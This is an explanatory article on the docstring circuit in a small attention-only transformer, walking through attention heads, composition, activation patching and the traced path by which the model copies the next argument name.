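# Circuits for code completion in small pretrained transformers

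## Attention-only transformers and the docstring task

A circuit, in research on neural networks, is a small part of a trained model that carries out one recognisable behaviour. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to turn a network's learned weights back into an algorithm that a person can follow. Code suits the purpose, because so much of it repeats by rule, and even small language models trained partly on Python pick up some of the rules. One of them concerns the docstring, the block of text at the top of a Python function that describes what the function does and often lists its arguments:

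```python
def handle(load, size, files, last):
    """green table north

    :param load: river paper
    :param size: early coat
    :param
```

The next word is almost certainly `files`. This follows from the order of the arguments in the first line, since the descriptions are random words. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) traces how a very small transformer completes prompts of this kind. The four argument names above come from that paper. The model gets the name right about 75% of the time.

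### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary of typically about 50,000 entries. In the docstring prompts, each argument name and each `param` is a single token. The model then predicts the next token at every position, but the docstring task uses only the prediction at the last `param`.

At each position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector looked up by token, and models in the style of GPT-2 add a second learned vector for the position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which is the source of much of the vocabulary here, treats the stream as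 a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and a component in the last layer can read what a component in the first layer added, even if nothing in between used it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

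Researchers tracing a circuit usually watch the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the strongest wrong one. If $\ell$ stands for a logit and $p$ for a probability, then

$$\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}},$$

so a difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 1 means that the right one is about 2.7 times as likely. The subtraction removes whatever raises both scores equally. In the docstring, that includes everything telling the model that some argument name should come next, as opposed to a bracket or a `def`. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted exactly this, since they were only asking how the model picks one name out of several. Their wrong answer is the highest-scoring of the other argument names, and they pick it afresh for each measurement. One consequence is easy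 to miss: a positive logit difference shows that `files` beats the other names, and leaves open whether it beats every other token in the vocabulary.

### The two jobs of an attention head

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. The usual notation is layer.head, with both numbered from zero, so head 1.4 is the fifth head in the second layer.

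A head has two jobs, and it does them with separate weights. The first is to settle where to read from. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position $i$ and $x_j$ for the stream at a position $j$ that is no later than $i$. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from each candidate, takes the dot product of the two as a score, and applies a softmax across the candidates:

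$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. (Standard implementations also divide each score by the square root of the head's dimension, which doesn't affect the argument.) The causal mask restricts attention to earlier positions so that the model can't access the token it is supposed to predict.

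The second job is to settle what to copy. The head computes a value from each position, averages the values using the weights $A_{ij}$, and maps the result back into the residual stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_V x_j.$$

As an invented example, suppose that only three earlier tokens matter to a head at the last `param`: `size`, a comma and `files`, with scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which gives attention weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If full attention to an argument name would add 4 to that name's logit, and the comma contributes nothing, the head adds about 2.7 to the logit for `files` and 1.0 to the logit for `size`. If no other component affects these logits, they differ by 1.7, which makes `files` roughly five times as likely as `size`. A head can therefore favour the right answer while giving about a quarter of its attention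 to a wrong one.

The split between the two jobs also limits what a head can do. Once the attention weights are set, a given source token contributes the same thing whatever the current token is. Elhage and colleagues found this effect in one-layer models. A head that reads from "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

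### Composition and the induction head

In the first layer, the stream at the position of `files` holds only that token and its position, with no record that `size` came just before. A first-layer head reading from the last `param` therefore cannot identify `files` as the name that follows `size`. One head has to add that information to the stream, and a head in a later layer has to read it. This is called composition, and it comes in three kinds, depending on which of the later head's inputs uses the earlier head's output.

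In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, so information gathered at the current position changes where the later head reads from. In K-composition, it enters the key, so information gathered at a source position changes how well that position matches the query. In V-composition, it enters the value, so information gathered at a source position changes what the later head copies from there, but not its attention weights. Through V-composition, two successive heads that each copy from one token back can carry information two tokens forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

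The standard example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose `size files` appeared earlier in the text and `size` has just appeared again. A two-layer model can predict `files` as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head (a head that attends to the token just before the current one) acts at the position of `files`. It attends to `size` and adds to the stream at `files` the information "the token before this one is `size`".
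2. In the second layer, the induction head acts at the second `size`. Its query encodes the current token, `size`, and its keys encode which token came before each position. The best match is the position of `files`.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position and raises the logit for `files`.

The composition in step 2 is K-composition because the first head's output makes the key match. Although the key and the value are computed from the same vector, the match depends on the record of `size`, while the copy depends on `files` itself.

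Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes a second way to make the same prediction, using Q-composition. The first head attends from the second `size` back to the first and copies its position. The later head shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. This works only if the residual stream carries absolute positions.

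In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the only kind of composition that stood out was K-composition with a single first-layer head. They estimated this from the weights, by multiplying one head's matrices by another's and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. The chart of these estimates now carries a correction for a software bug, but when they separately tested removing the V-composition terms, they also found that those terms mattered little. The better evidence for the account is behavioural. When they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, which memorised phrases could not explain.

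Induction alone would complete the docstring incorrectly, however. The current token is `param`, which was followed earlier by `load` and `size`, so a plain induction head would repeat one of them. To predict `files`, the model has to get from `size` in the docstring to `size` in the function definition, and from there to the next argument. The circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak describe does this with three levels of composition.

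### Leaving out the MLP layers

An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention layers move information between positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately by expanding its vector, applying a non-linear function to each element, and projecting the result back down.

An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers, which makes its circuits easier to trace for two reasons. First, attention heads are the only components between the embedding and the logits, so there are fewer components to examine. Second, if one holds the attention weights fixed and sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Each logit can therefore be split into separate contributions from each path through the heads. Elhage and colleagues also had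 a less principled reason for leaving out MLP layers, as they had had much less success in understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness of their work.

Attention-only transformers omit the MLPs, which usually hold two-thirds of the weights in a standard layer. In a layer of width $d$, the four attention matrices hold $4d^2$ weights, while the MLP usually expands to $4d$ dimensions and back, which takes $8d^2$. An attention-only analysis can explain even less of an ordinary model than the remaining third suggests, because many heads there read from MLP outputs or feed into them. Nanda adds that attention-only models are not very good at predicting text and that nobody uses them in practice.

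It is less clear how much this matters for docstrings. Heimersheim and Janiak report some initial success in finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs, but give no details. One would expect attention heads to move names between positions even in models with MLPs. The later work on weight-sparse models keeps the MLPs and instead simplifies the network by forcing nearly all the weights to zero during training.

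### The model attn-only-4l

The docstring circuit is in attn-only-4l, a four-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its attention layers have about 4.2 million weights. MLP layers of the usual size would have added about 8.4 million more.

Neel Nanda trained the model as one of a family of toy models with one to four layers, and released them through TransformerLens, his open-source library for reading and editing a model's activations. He published the one-layer version as *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code*, named for its one layer, its width of 512, and its training text from C4 (a large collection of web pages) and code. In a comment on Heimersheim and Janiak's post, Nanda put the training data at 22 billion tokens, of which only about 4 billion were Python. He gave these figures as a caution that a model this small and this briefly trained may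 fail at a task because it lacked the data or capacity, even if its architecture would have allowed a solution.

The toy model attn-only-4l was trained to predict the next token in ordinary text and code, and it learned the docstring behaviour without being trained specifically for it. This is its main advantage as a test case over a network trained on one artificial puzzle, where the researcher has largely decided in advance what there is to find.

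Heimersheim and Janiak found the docstring circuit in an attention-only transformer, which is much smaller than GPT-2 small and, unlike it, has no MLP layers. Some web pages wrongly place the circuit in GPT-2 small, possibly confusing it with the indirect object identification circuit, which other researchers found there. That circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Heimersheim and Janiak mention it as earlier work and compare some of its heads with those in the docstring circuit.

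### Patching and ablation

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on what it read. Activation patching tests this by running the model on two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted copy with certain tokens replaced, and overwriting one activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. Heimersheim and Janiak mostly patch corrupted activations into the clean run. If the corrupted prompt replaces `files` with another word, and patching one head's output lowers the logit difference, then that output carried information about `files` that the model was using.

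Ablation methods remove a component's contribution and differ in what they put in its place. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, so patching from a corrupted prompt is one form of it. Mean ablation uses the component's average value over many prompts. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can mislead. Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could break the model on every task, including those for which the activation carries no information. Mean ablation avoids that problem, but the average may be a value that the model never produces. If the activations all lie on a circle, for instance, their mean is the centre. A resampled value is one that the component does produce on some prompt, though the result then depends on which prompts the researcher draws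 from.

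## Choosing a behaviour and writing the test prompts

A circuit explains how a model behaves on a particular set of prompts, as measured by a particular score. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe a process in which a researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that bring it out and chooses a score before dividing the model into units and patching away those the behaviour does not need. These early choices mattered a good deal for docstrings, because a model can complete an ordinary docstring correctly in several ways.

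### Finding the task

Heimersheim and Janiak chose their model before their task. They scanned a dataset of code for examples on which attn-only-4l did much better than a similar three-layer model. They took the idea from a list of open problems by Nanda, who had suggested running two such models over a lot of text and looking for the tokens whose probabilities differed most. Induction heads need two layers, so a one-layer attention-only model cannot have them. A large gap between the three-layer and four-layer models might likewise point to a mechanism that needs the fourth layer. Docstrings were the clearest example they found.

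Depth is probably not the reason for the gap, though. The circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak described needs only three levels of composition, so three layers should be enough. In the comments on their post, one of them says that three-layer models with MLPs, otherwise built the same way, can do the task. MLP layers do not move information between positions, so these models must carry the argument names with their three attention layers. The commenter attributes the attention-only three-layer model's failure to coincidence and predicts that it would learn the task if it were wider or had more heads. Nanda similarly suggested that the smaller model lacked capacity or data.

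The sizes of the models fit the capacity explanation. At a width of 512, the three-layer attention-only model has about 3.1 million attention weights, and attn-only-4l has 4.2 million. A three-layer model with MLPs of the usual size has about 9.4 million attention and MLP weights combined. But MLPs also add a kind of computation that attention lacks, so the success of models with MLPs doesn't show that capacity is the cause. Training a wider three-layer attention-only model would be a more direct test, but Heimersheim and Janiak do not report doing this.

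Docstrings are still a reasonable choice, because the scan found a behaviour that a very small model can perform, that follows a rule a person can state, and that plain induction gets wrong. But the scan can't show that the behaviour needs four layers. It compared only one trained model of each depth, and a search for the largest gaps between two models will tend to find accidents of training as well as real differences in what the models could learn.

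### Three rules that give the same answer

Real code would make a poor test because a model can often guess an argument's name from its meaning or from having seen the function before. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore used random words for the names and descriptions in their prompts. Their functions also take `self` as the first argument, as methods of a Python class do, and the docstring omits it by convention.

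In the short prompt from the previous section, the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has described the first two. At least three rules lead to `files`:

- **Matching.** Take the argument described on the previous docstring line, `size`, find it in the definition, and predict the argument that follows it there.
- **Counting.** This is the third `param` line, so predict the third argument in the definition, whatever the other lines contain.
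- **Suppression.** Consider all the arguments in the definition, rule out those that have already appeared twice, and prefer the earlier of the ones that remain.

Heimersheim and Janiak call the matching rule "docstring induction". They were quite certain that the model implements both matching and counting to some degree, which surprised them because either would be enough. A brief check suggested that the model's counting was less robust and generalised less well. They did not investigate why the model has both.

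They chose to study matching alone, and separated it from the other rules by adding arguments to the definition. The example below keeps the arguments of a prompt that Conmy and colleagues print, but has different words in parts of the docstring:

```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """quiet window lamp

    :param state: morning bridge
    :param size: pattern design
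    :param
```

The right answer is now `shape`. Matching still predicts it, because `shape` follows `size` in the definition. Counting gives `state`, the third argument after `self` (or `obj`, if the count includes `self`). Suppression rules out `state` and `size`, so it predicts `files`, the earliest name left. The two names in front of `state` separate the rules because they shift the count and give suppression an earlier unused name to predict. Extra names at the end of the definition would not have had either effect.

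The other mechanisms can still operate when the prompts contain added arguments. If some heads count lines, they presumably still raise the logit of a wrong name. Suppression may help a little by ruling out two of the five wrong answers. The longer prompts ensure only that a model relying on counting or suppression alone would get the answer wrong. They also narrow what the circuit can explain. On an ordinary docstring, where all the rules give the same answer, part of the model's accuracy may come from line-counting heads that the circuit leaves out.

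Later work has not always kept the extra arguments. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and includes docstrings among its tasks. Its example has a function with arguments `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, a docstring that describes `a` and `b`, and the answer `c`. All three rules produce `c`, but so does continuing the alphabet, which doesn't require reading the definition. A circuit found with such a prompt could be a mixture of several mechanisms, even if it reproduces the model's output faithfully. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez, Nazaret et al., 2024) also gives the short prompt as its example, but it tests the circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak traced on the longer prompts.

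### What the extra arguments cost

On the short prompts, attn-only-4l picks the right name about 75% of the time. On the longer ones, its accuracy falls to 56% and the mean logit difference is 0.5. That difference corresponds to the right name being about 1.6 times as likely as the most likely alternative. Chance is 17%, since the definition contains six names besides `self`.

One in six is a lenient standard, because a model could beat it by ruling out the two names already described and guessing among the rest. That strategy would score 25% on the longer prompts and 50% on the short ones, where only two names would remain. Compared with those scores, the model's 56% on the longer prompts is at least as impressive as its 75% on the short ones.

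Heimersheim and Janiak attribute the drop to the prompt being odd and its answer less clear. A docstring normally starts with the first argument, but this one skips two. Competition from counting and the larger number of wrong names to choose from could also explain part of the drop. The two accuracy figures can't separate these causes.

The figures are also approximate. All the experiments used a batch of 50 prompts, so 56% is 28 right answers, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Conmy and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 0.48 for the full model, which agrees well. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu and colleagues (2024) sampled prompts from the published dataset and put accuracy between 60% and 65%. Sampling could easily produce that difference.

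Hsu and colleagues then discarded the prompts that the model got wrong. On the rest, the mean logit difference was 3.66. They compared the right name only with others in the function's signature, which may explain some of the increase, but most of it probably comes from dropping the failures. This filtering gives a cleaner signal to trace, but any resulting circuit describes only how the model succeeds and doesn't explain why it chooses the wrong name on more than a third of the original prompts.

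### Labelling the tokens

Because the words change from prompt to prompt, Heimersheim and Janiak label tokens by their role:

| Part of the prompt | Words in the example above | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, after `self` | `files`, `obj`, `state`, `size`, `shape`, `option` | rand1, rand2, A_def, B_def, C_def, rand3 |
| First `param` line | `param`, `state` | param_1, A_doc |
| Second `param` line | `param`, `size` | param_2, B_doc |
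| Third `param` line | `param` | param_3 |

A_def and A_doc label the same word in the definition and the docstring, and B_def and B_doc do the same for a second word. C appears only once, as C_def, because the model's task is to supply its second appearance. The labels param_1 to param_3 distinguish three copies of the same token, and the model must predict C at param_3. Commas also have labels, so the comma after B_def is ,_B. Everything marked `rand` is a filler word.

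The labels distinguish positions as well as words because a head can behave differently at each position. B_def and B_doc start with the same token embedding, but the matching rule uses B_doc to identify the argument to look for and B_def to locate it in the definition.

### Scoring a prediction

The score is the logit difference between C and the strongest wrong name. As an invented example, suppose that the model gives `shape` a logit of 14.2, `files` 13.7, `state` 13.4 and every other name less than 13. The logit difference is then

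$$14.2 - 13.7 = 0.5.$$

Suppose next that patching one head lowers `shape` to 13.1 and raises `state` to 13.9. The strongest wrong name is now `state`, so the logit difference becomes

$$13.1 - 13.9 = -0.8,$$

a change of −1.3. If the researcher had kept `files` as the wrong answer throughout, the measured change would have been only −1.1. This is why Heimersheim and Janiak find the strongest wrong name afresh each time. They also include the replacement words from the corrupted prompts among the wrong names, since patching can make the model predict one of those.

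The subtraction cancels anything that raises every name's logit equally, so patching with this score cannot detect a head that only makes argument names in general more likely. If `return` had a logit of 16 in the example above, the most likely next token would not be an argument name, but the score would still be 0.5. The circuit therefore explains only part of how the model completes a docstring.

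### Three ways to corrupt the prompt

Each corrupted prompt replaces certain names with random words, so that one piece of information is missing.

| Corruption | Tokens replaced | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | C_def | Which word is the answer |
| Random def | A_def and B_def | Where the described arguments stand in the definition |
| Random doc | A_doc and B_doc | Which arguments the docstring has described |

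With random answer, the matching rule still leads to the same position in the definition, but that position holds a different word. Random def and random doc both leave `size` without a match, but they remove different halves of it, so patching with random def traces information from the definition and patching with random doc traces information from the docstring. Conmy and colleagues, and Hsu and colleagues, randomise the names in both places. That suits a program that needs a single corrupted dataset, but it cannot show which piece of information a head carries.

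All three corruptions keep the prompt's frame, including `def`, `param` and the punctuation. The number of arguments and docstring lines therefore stays the same. A head that only counts lines should give nearly the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching would not pick it up. Suppression is harder to exclude, because random doc also removes the repetition of `size`. A fall in the logit difference could then come partly from the model no longer suppressing `size`.

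Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embedding. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with word replacement on 200 docstring prompts, corrupting only C_def. They patched in the opposite direction, from clean to corrupted, and looked for heads whose effect at some position was more than two standard deviations from the average. With word replacement, they found seven heads when they measured logit difference, three when they measured change in the whole output distribution, and two when they measured the probability of the right answer. With noise, they found fourteen, five and two. Only two heads, both in the last layer, appeared under all six combinations of corruption method and measure.

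Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, because noise can put the model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. They also prefer logit difference to probability, which can miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Janiak had already made both choices. The spread from two to fourteen is still a reason to treat any list of important heads with caution, because the list depends partly on how the researcher looked for them.

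### Where the prompts can mislead

The choice of replacement word can also matter. Heimersheim and Janiak once corrupted `param` by substituting `arg`, which a programmer might regard as equivalent. The results confused them until they noticed that the model treats `param` specially. The attention pattern of head 0.2, in the first layer, changes depending on the token. The model also treats `self` very differently from ordinary argument names. A careless substitution therefore removes the information under study and also disturbs a head that responds to one particular word. To avoid this, they swapped argument names only for words that the model handles in the same way.

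A different risk of a fixed template is that a rule based on position alone could solve the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the docstring prompts all follow nearly the same format and differ only in their variable names. C_def is always the fifth argument after `self`, so the rule "predict the fifth argument" would score 100%. The model had no reason to learn this rule, since it wasn't trained on these prompts. Patching also shows that the model depends on the names in the docstring, which the rule would ignore. But the fixed format limits the results to one arrangement of arguments, with two before A and one after C.

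The prompts also do not show why the model does not copy `pattern`, a question raised by a reader of the original post. Two tokens after B (`size`) comes C (`shape`) in the definition, where a comma separates them, and the description word `pattern` in the docstring, where a colon does. A mechanism that finds an earlier `size` and moves two tokens forward could therefore arrive at either word.

The reply offered two guesses. The head that carries B forward in the definition might act only inside a function definition, perhaps because an earlier head has detected the `def` keyword. Or another head might reduce attention to words that have already appeared twice, which would make `size` in the docstring a less likely starting point. The experiments can't distinguish between these, because copying the description word would be equally wrong on the clean and the corrupted prompts. The score also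 compares C only with other argument names, so it wouldn't change if the logit of `pattern` rose. A test would have to count the description words as possible wrong answers and vary the text around B_doc until the model began to copy them.

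## Tracing the argument name through the layers

To choose `shape` in the longer example prompt, attn-only-4l has to use three earlier words: `size` in the docstring, `size` in the definition, and `shape` itself. Each corruption removes information about one of these words (two corruptions also replace `state`), so Heimersheim and Janiak could trace the words one at a time. For each corruption, they ran two patching experiments on their batch of 50 prompts. They patched the residual stream to find where the information was after each layer, then patched individual heads to find which ones had moved it.

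### Where the information is after each layer

The residual-stream experiment ran the model on a clean prompt but overwrote the stream at one token position and depth with the stream from the corrupted prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual on the altered stream. Repeating this for every position and depth produced a grid of logit differences. If the logit difference falls, the stream at that point held the information that the corruption removes, and later layers still needed it there.

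The grid shows only the copies of B's identity that the model is still using, so a position can hold information without showing up in the grid. The stream at B_def nearly always contains B's identity, even in late layers, because the embedding stays in the sum. But once a head has copied B elsewhere and later heads read the copy, overwriting the stream at B_def doesn't make the completion worse.

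*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 tutorial on these techniques, gives a useful rule for reading such grids: information can move only to later positions and later layers. Every path has to run forwards through the prompt and end at param_3, where the model makes its prediction. These are the positions where patching had its main effects:

| Depth | C_def replaced | A_def and B_def replaced | A_doc and B_doc replaced |
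|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | C_def | B_def (A_def slightly) | B_doc |
| After layer 0 | C_def | B_def | B_doc |
| After layer 1 | C_def | the comma after B_def (B_def less so) | param_3 |
| After layer 2 | C_def | C_def | param_3 |
| After layer 3 | param_3 | param_3 | param_3 |

The result in the last row was inevitable, because no attention layer remains after layer 3 and only the stream at param_3 can still affect the prediction there.

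### Copying the answer in the last layer

When C_def is the corrupted word, the information stays at the C_def position until the last layer, then appears at param_3. Some head in layer 3 must therefore read from C_def and write to param_3, since only attention heads move information between positions in an attention-only model.

To identify the head, Heimersheim and Janiak patched the output of one head at one position, leaving the rest of the stream there unchanged, and repeated this for all 32 heads at every position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, writing to param_3, had the strongest effects. On the clean prompts, both heads attend from param_3 to all the argument names, but about twice as much to C_def as to the others. Heimersheim and Janiak named them argument mover heads because they copy an argument's name to the position where the model uses it. They resemble the name mover heads in the indirect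 object identification circuit.

Attending twice as much to the right name is a modest preference. If a head divided all its attention among the six names in the definition, with equal shares for the five wrong ones, the right name would get 2/7 of the attention and each wrong name 1/7. That difference is a seventh of what it would be if the head attended only to the right name. Because attention weights come from a softmax, a ratio of two means that the score for C_def is higher by only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. So the movers raise the logits of all the argument names, and raise the right one somewhat more, which fits the model's mean logit difference of only 0.5.

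Several other heads had smaller effects. Head 2.3 also writes a little useful information to param_3, but it attends to all the names in the definition, not just the right one. Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2 write information about C at C_def itself, but they don't move it closer to the position where the model makes its prediction. Heimersheim and Janiak examined only 0.5 and 1.2 in detail.

### The path through the definition

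The movers need a way to distinguish `shape` from the other names. In the definition, `shape` is the name that follows `size`. Corrupting A_def and B_def shows how the model records this.

B matters far more than A. Replacing A_def has only a small effect, so the model relies mainly on the one argument before the answer and doesn't need to match the whole sequence `state, size`. B's identity starts at B_def, moves to the comma after it during layer 1, and reaches C_def during layer 2. It passes through the comma because the comma is between the two names.

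In the head-patching experiment, exactly two heads fit these moves. Head 1.4 writes to the comma and attends strongly to B_def. Head 2.0 writes to C_def and attends strongly to the comma. Both attend roughly one token back but spread their attention over the last few tokens, sometimes including the current one, so Heimersheim and Janiak call them fuzzy previous-token heads. After layer 2, the stream at C_def holds both `shape`, from its embedding, and information that `size` came shortly before.

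In the grid, overwriting the stream at B_def after layer 1 still does some damage, even though the comma has become more important. Heimersheim and Janiak say only that the two positions seem to share a role. Head 2.0 attends to several recent tokens, so it may also read `size` directly from two tokens back. The comma would then be the main route, but not the only one.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 show up again in this experiment even though C_def is intact, because B affects where they attend. Patching also showed that head 2.2 works against the circuit, since corrupting its output improved the model's score. Researchers had found similar "negative heads" in the indirect object identification circuit, and Heimersheim and Janiak left this one for later work.

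### The path through the docstring

The record at C_def is useful only if the last `param` position also carries the information that the next name is the one after `size`. That information has to come from the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak corrupted A_doc and B_doc and found that the model doesn't use A_doc at all. B_doc matters at its own position until layer 1, which carries B's identity directly to param_3. The information stays in the stream there through layer 2, until the movers use it in layer 3.

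Head 1.4 is again responsible. Patching its output at param_3 changes the logit difference a great deal. From that position, it attends to B_doc (`size`), the token after `param` on the previous docstring line, as an induction head would. It also attends weakly to `state`, which follows `param` on the line before that.

Head 1.4 fetches `size`, the last argument described, and later heads use that word to search the definition. `size` would be wrong as a prediction, but the circuit uses it only as an intermediate step.

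Head 1.4 therefore acts as a fuzzy previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at param_3. The patching results alone don't prove that the head behaves differently at the two positions, since one unusual attention rule might explain both. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this separately.

### Heads whose output does not change

An induction head in layer 1 depends on a previous-token head in layer 0. Here, that earlier head would have to record at `size` that the previous token was `param`. No such previous-token head appeared in the three experiments.

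Patching can't detect the missing head because its output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. That output depends only on the token before B_doc, which is always `param`. Patching misses heads that only count lines for the same reason.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer is a country.

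Heimersheim and Janiak looked for the missing head by replacing param_2 and examining the attention patterns of the heads in layer 0. Head 0.2 mattered in this quick experiment and attended from B_doc to param_2, as the missing head should. They concluded that it was probably the previous-token head, but were less sure of it than of the others. The experiment is also a little hard to interpret because Head 0.2 responds to `param` differently from other words, so replacing that token could change where the head attends as well as what it copies.

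The three experiments did not detect head 0.4 for much the same reason. It supplies position information that makes head 1.4 attend more to the latest docstring line, and swapping one argument name for another doesn't change any positions. Heimersheim and Janiak found its role only when they asked why head 1.4 attends more to `size` than to `state`, although both follow a `param`.

Heimersheim and Janiak call heads 0.2 and 0.4 essential to the circuit, but Conmy and colleagues leave them out of their reference version because they consider them irrelevant under the docstring prompts. These positions are compatible because Conmy and colleagues remove a head by substituting its output on another docstring prompt, and the outputs of 0.2 and 0.4 barely change between such prompts. A circuit without these heads can therefore pass this kind of test without explaining how head 1.4 finds `size` in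 the docstring.

### Joining the two paths

By the start of layer 3, the model has stored B's identity at two positions. It is stored at param_3 as the argument that the docstring described last, and at C_def as the argument that comes before `shape`. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 compare the two.

The comparison is an ordinary attention score. Let $u$ be the vector that head 1.4 added at param_3, and $v$ the vector that head 2.0 added at C_def. The stream at each position is a sum, so, if one sets layer normalisation aside, the score that a mover gives to C_def includes the term

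$$(W_Q u) \cdot (W_K v).$$

According to Heimersheim and Janiak, this term is larger when $u$ and $v$ carry the same word. No other name in the definition has `size` just before it, so `shape` gets the highest score. The mover then copies `shape` and adds it to the prediction. It uses `size` only to select the position to copy from.

The table follows the example prompt through the whole circuit. Its definition contains `state, size, shape`, and its docstring has described `state` and `size`.

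| Layer | Head | Reads from | Writes to | Information carried | How a later head uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 (probably) | second `param` (param_2) | `size` in the docstring (B_doc) | `param` came just before | K-composition with 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | `size` in the docstring (B_doc) | last `param` (param_3) | the last argument described was `size` | Q-composition with 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | `size` in the definition (B_def) | the comma after it | `size` came just before | V-composition with 2.0 |
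| 2 | 2.0 | the comma after `size` | `shape` (C_def) | `size` came shortly before | K-composition with 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 and 3.6 | `shape` (C_def) | last `param` (param_3) | the answer is `shape` | none; it goes to the logits |

The movers' value input, which supplies the word `shape`, comes from the embedding at C_def, partly through head 0.5. Not counting head 0.5, each path passes through three heads in series. The docstring path runs through 0.2, 1.4 and a mover, and the definition path runs through 1.4, 2.0 and a mover. The three heads in each path correspond to the three levels of composition that Heimersheim and Janiak describe.

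The account also predicts that different corruptions should cause different failures. If the patch changes C_def, the two records of `size` still match, so the movers should attend to the same position and copy the replacement word from it. The logit difference should become negative, because the replacement counts as one of the wrong names. If the patch changes B in the docstring or the definition, the match fails and the movers should show little preference for any name. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* shows a similar contrast in GPT-2 small, using a prompt about a woman called Alex Hart. After a second "Alex", the model predicts "Hart". Patching in the stream from a prompt with the surname Carroll made the model predict "Carroll", while patching in a different first name left it with no clear preference between the two surnames.

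### How far the evidence supports the links

Heimersheim and Janiak inferred the Q, K and V labels from how the heads behave. They didn't test each connection separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is quite strong for the link from head 1.4 to head 2.0. After layer 1, the model depends mainly on the comma for B's identity. After layer 2, it depends only on C_def, so by then the movers can't be reading B from the comma. Head 2.0 is the only prominent head that writes to C_def in between. The V label is also plausible, because 2.0 seems to attend to recent tokens based on their position, so B's identity would affect what it copies more than where it attends.

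The K label on the link from 2.0 to the movers is an inference. Patching 2.0's output leaves the embedding of `shape` in place, so the movers can still copy the right word from C_def. If their output still becomes less useful, they are probably attending to C_def less. One could test this by restoring the movers' clean attention weights after the patch. If the label is right, most of the lost score should return.

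For head 1.4's output at param_3, the Q label follows almost directly from the position, because the movers compute their queries there. They could also read the output through their keys and values, but they attend mainly to names in the definition. We can't tell from the stream grid whether the movers read 1.4's output directly or through a layer 2 head at the same position. Path patching can distinguish these cases. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the researcher sends one component's altered output to only one chosen target, and every other component receives the normal version.

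Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for editing individual connections in early 2023, so they tested the circuit only as a set of heads. The most detailed list of the connections is in *Docstring official*, a later documentation page for auto_circuit, a Python library that tests circuits. It takes the connections from a set that Heimersheim defined for Conmy and colleagues. The library's programmer worked out the token positions from the original post and went over them briefly with Heimersheim, who thought them reasonable. The programmer noted in a comment that they were not entirely sure about at least one entry, a link from head 0.5 to the key of head 2.0.

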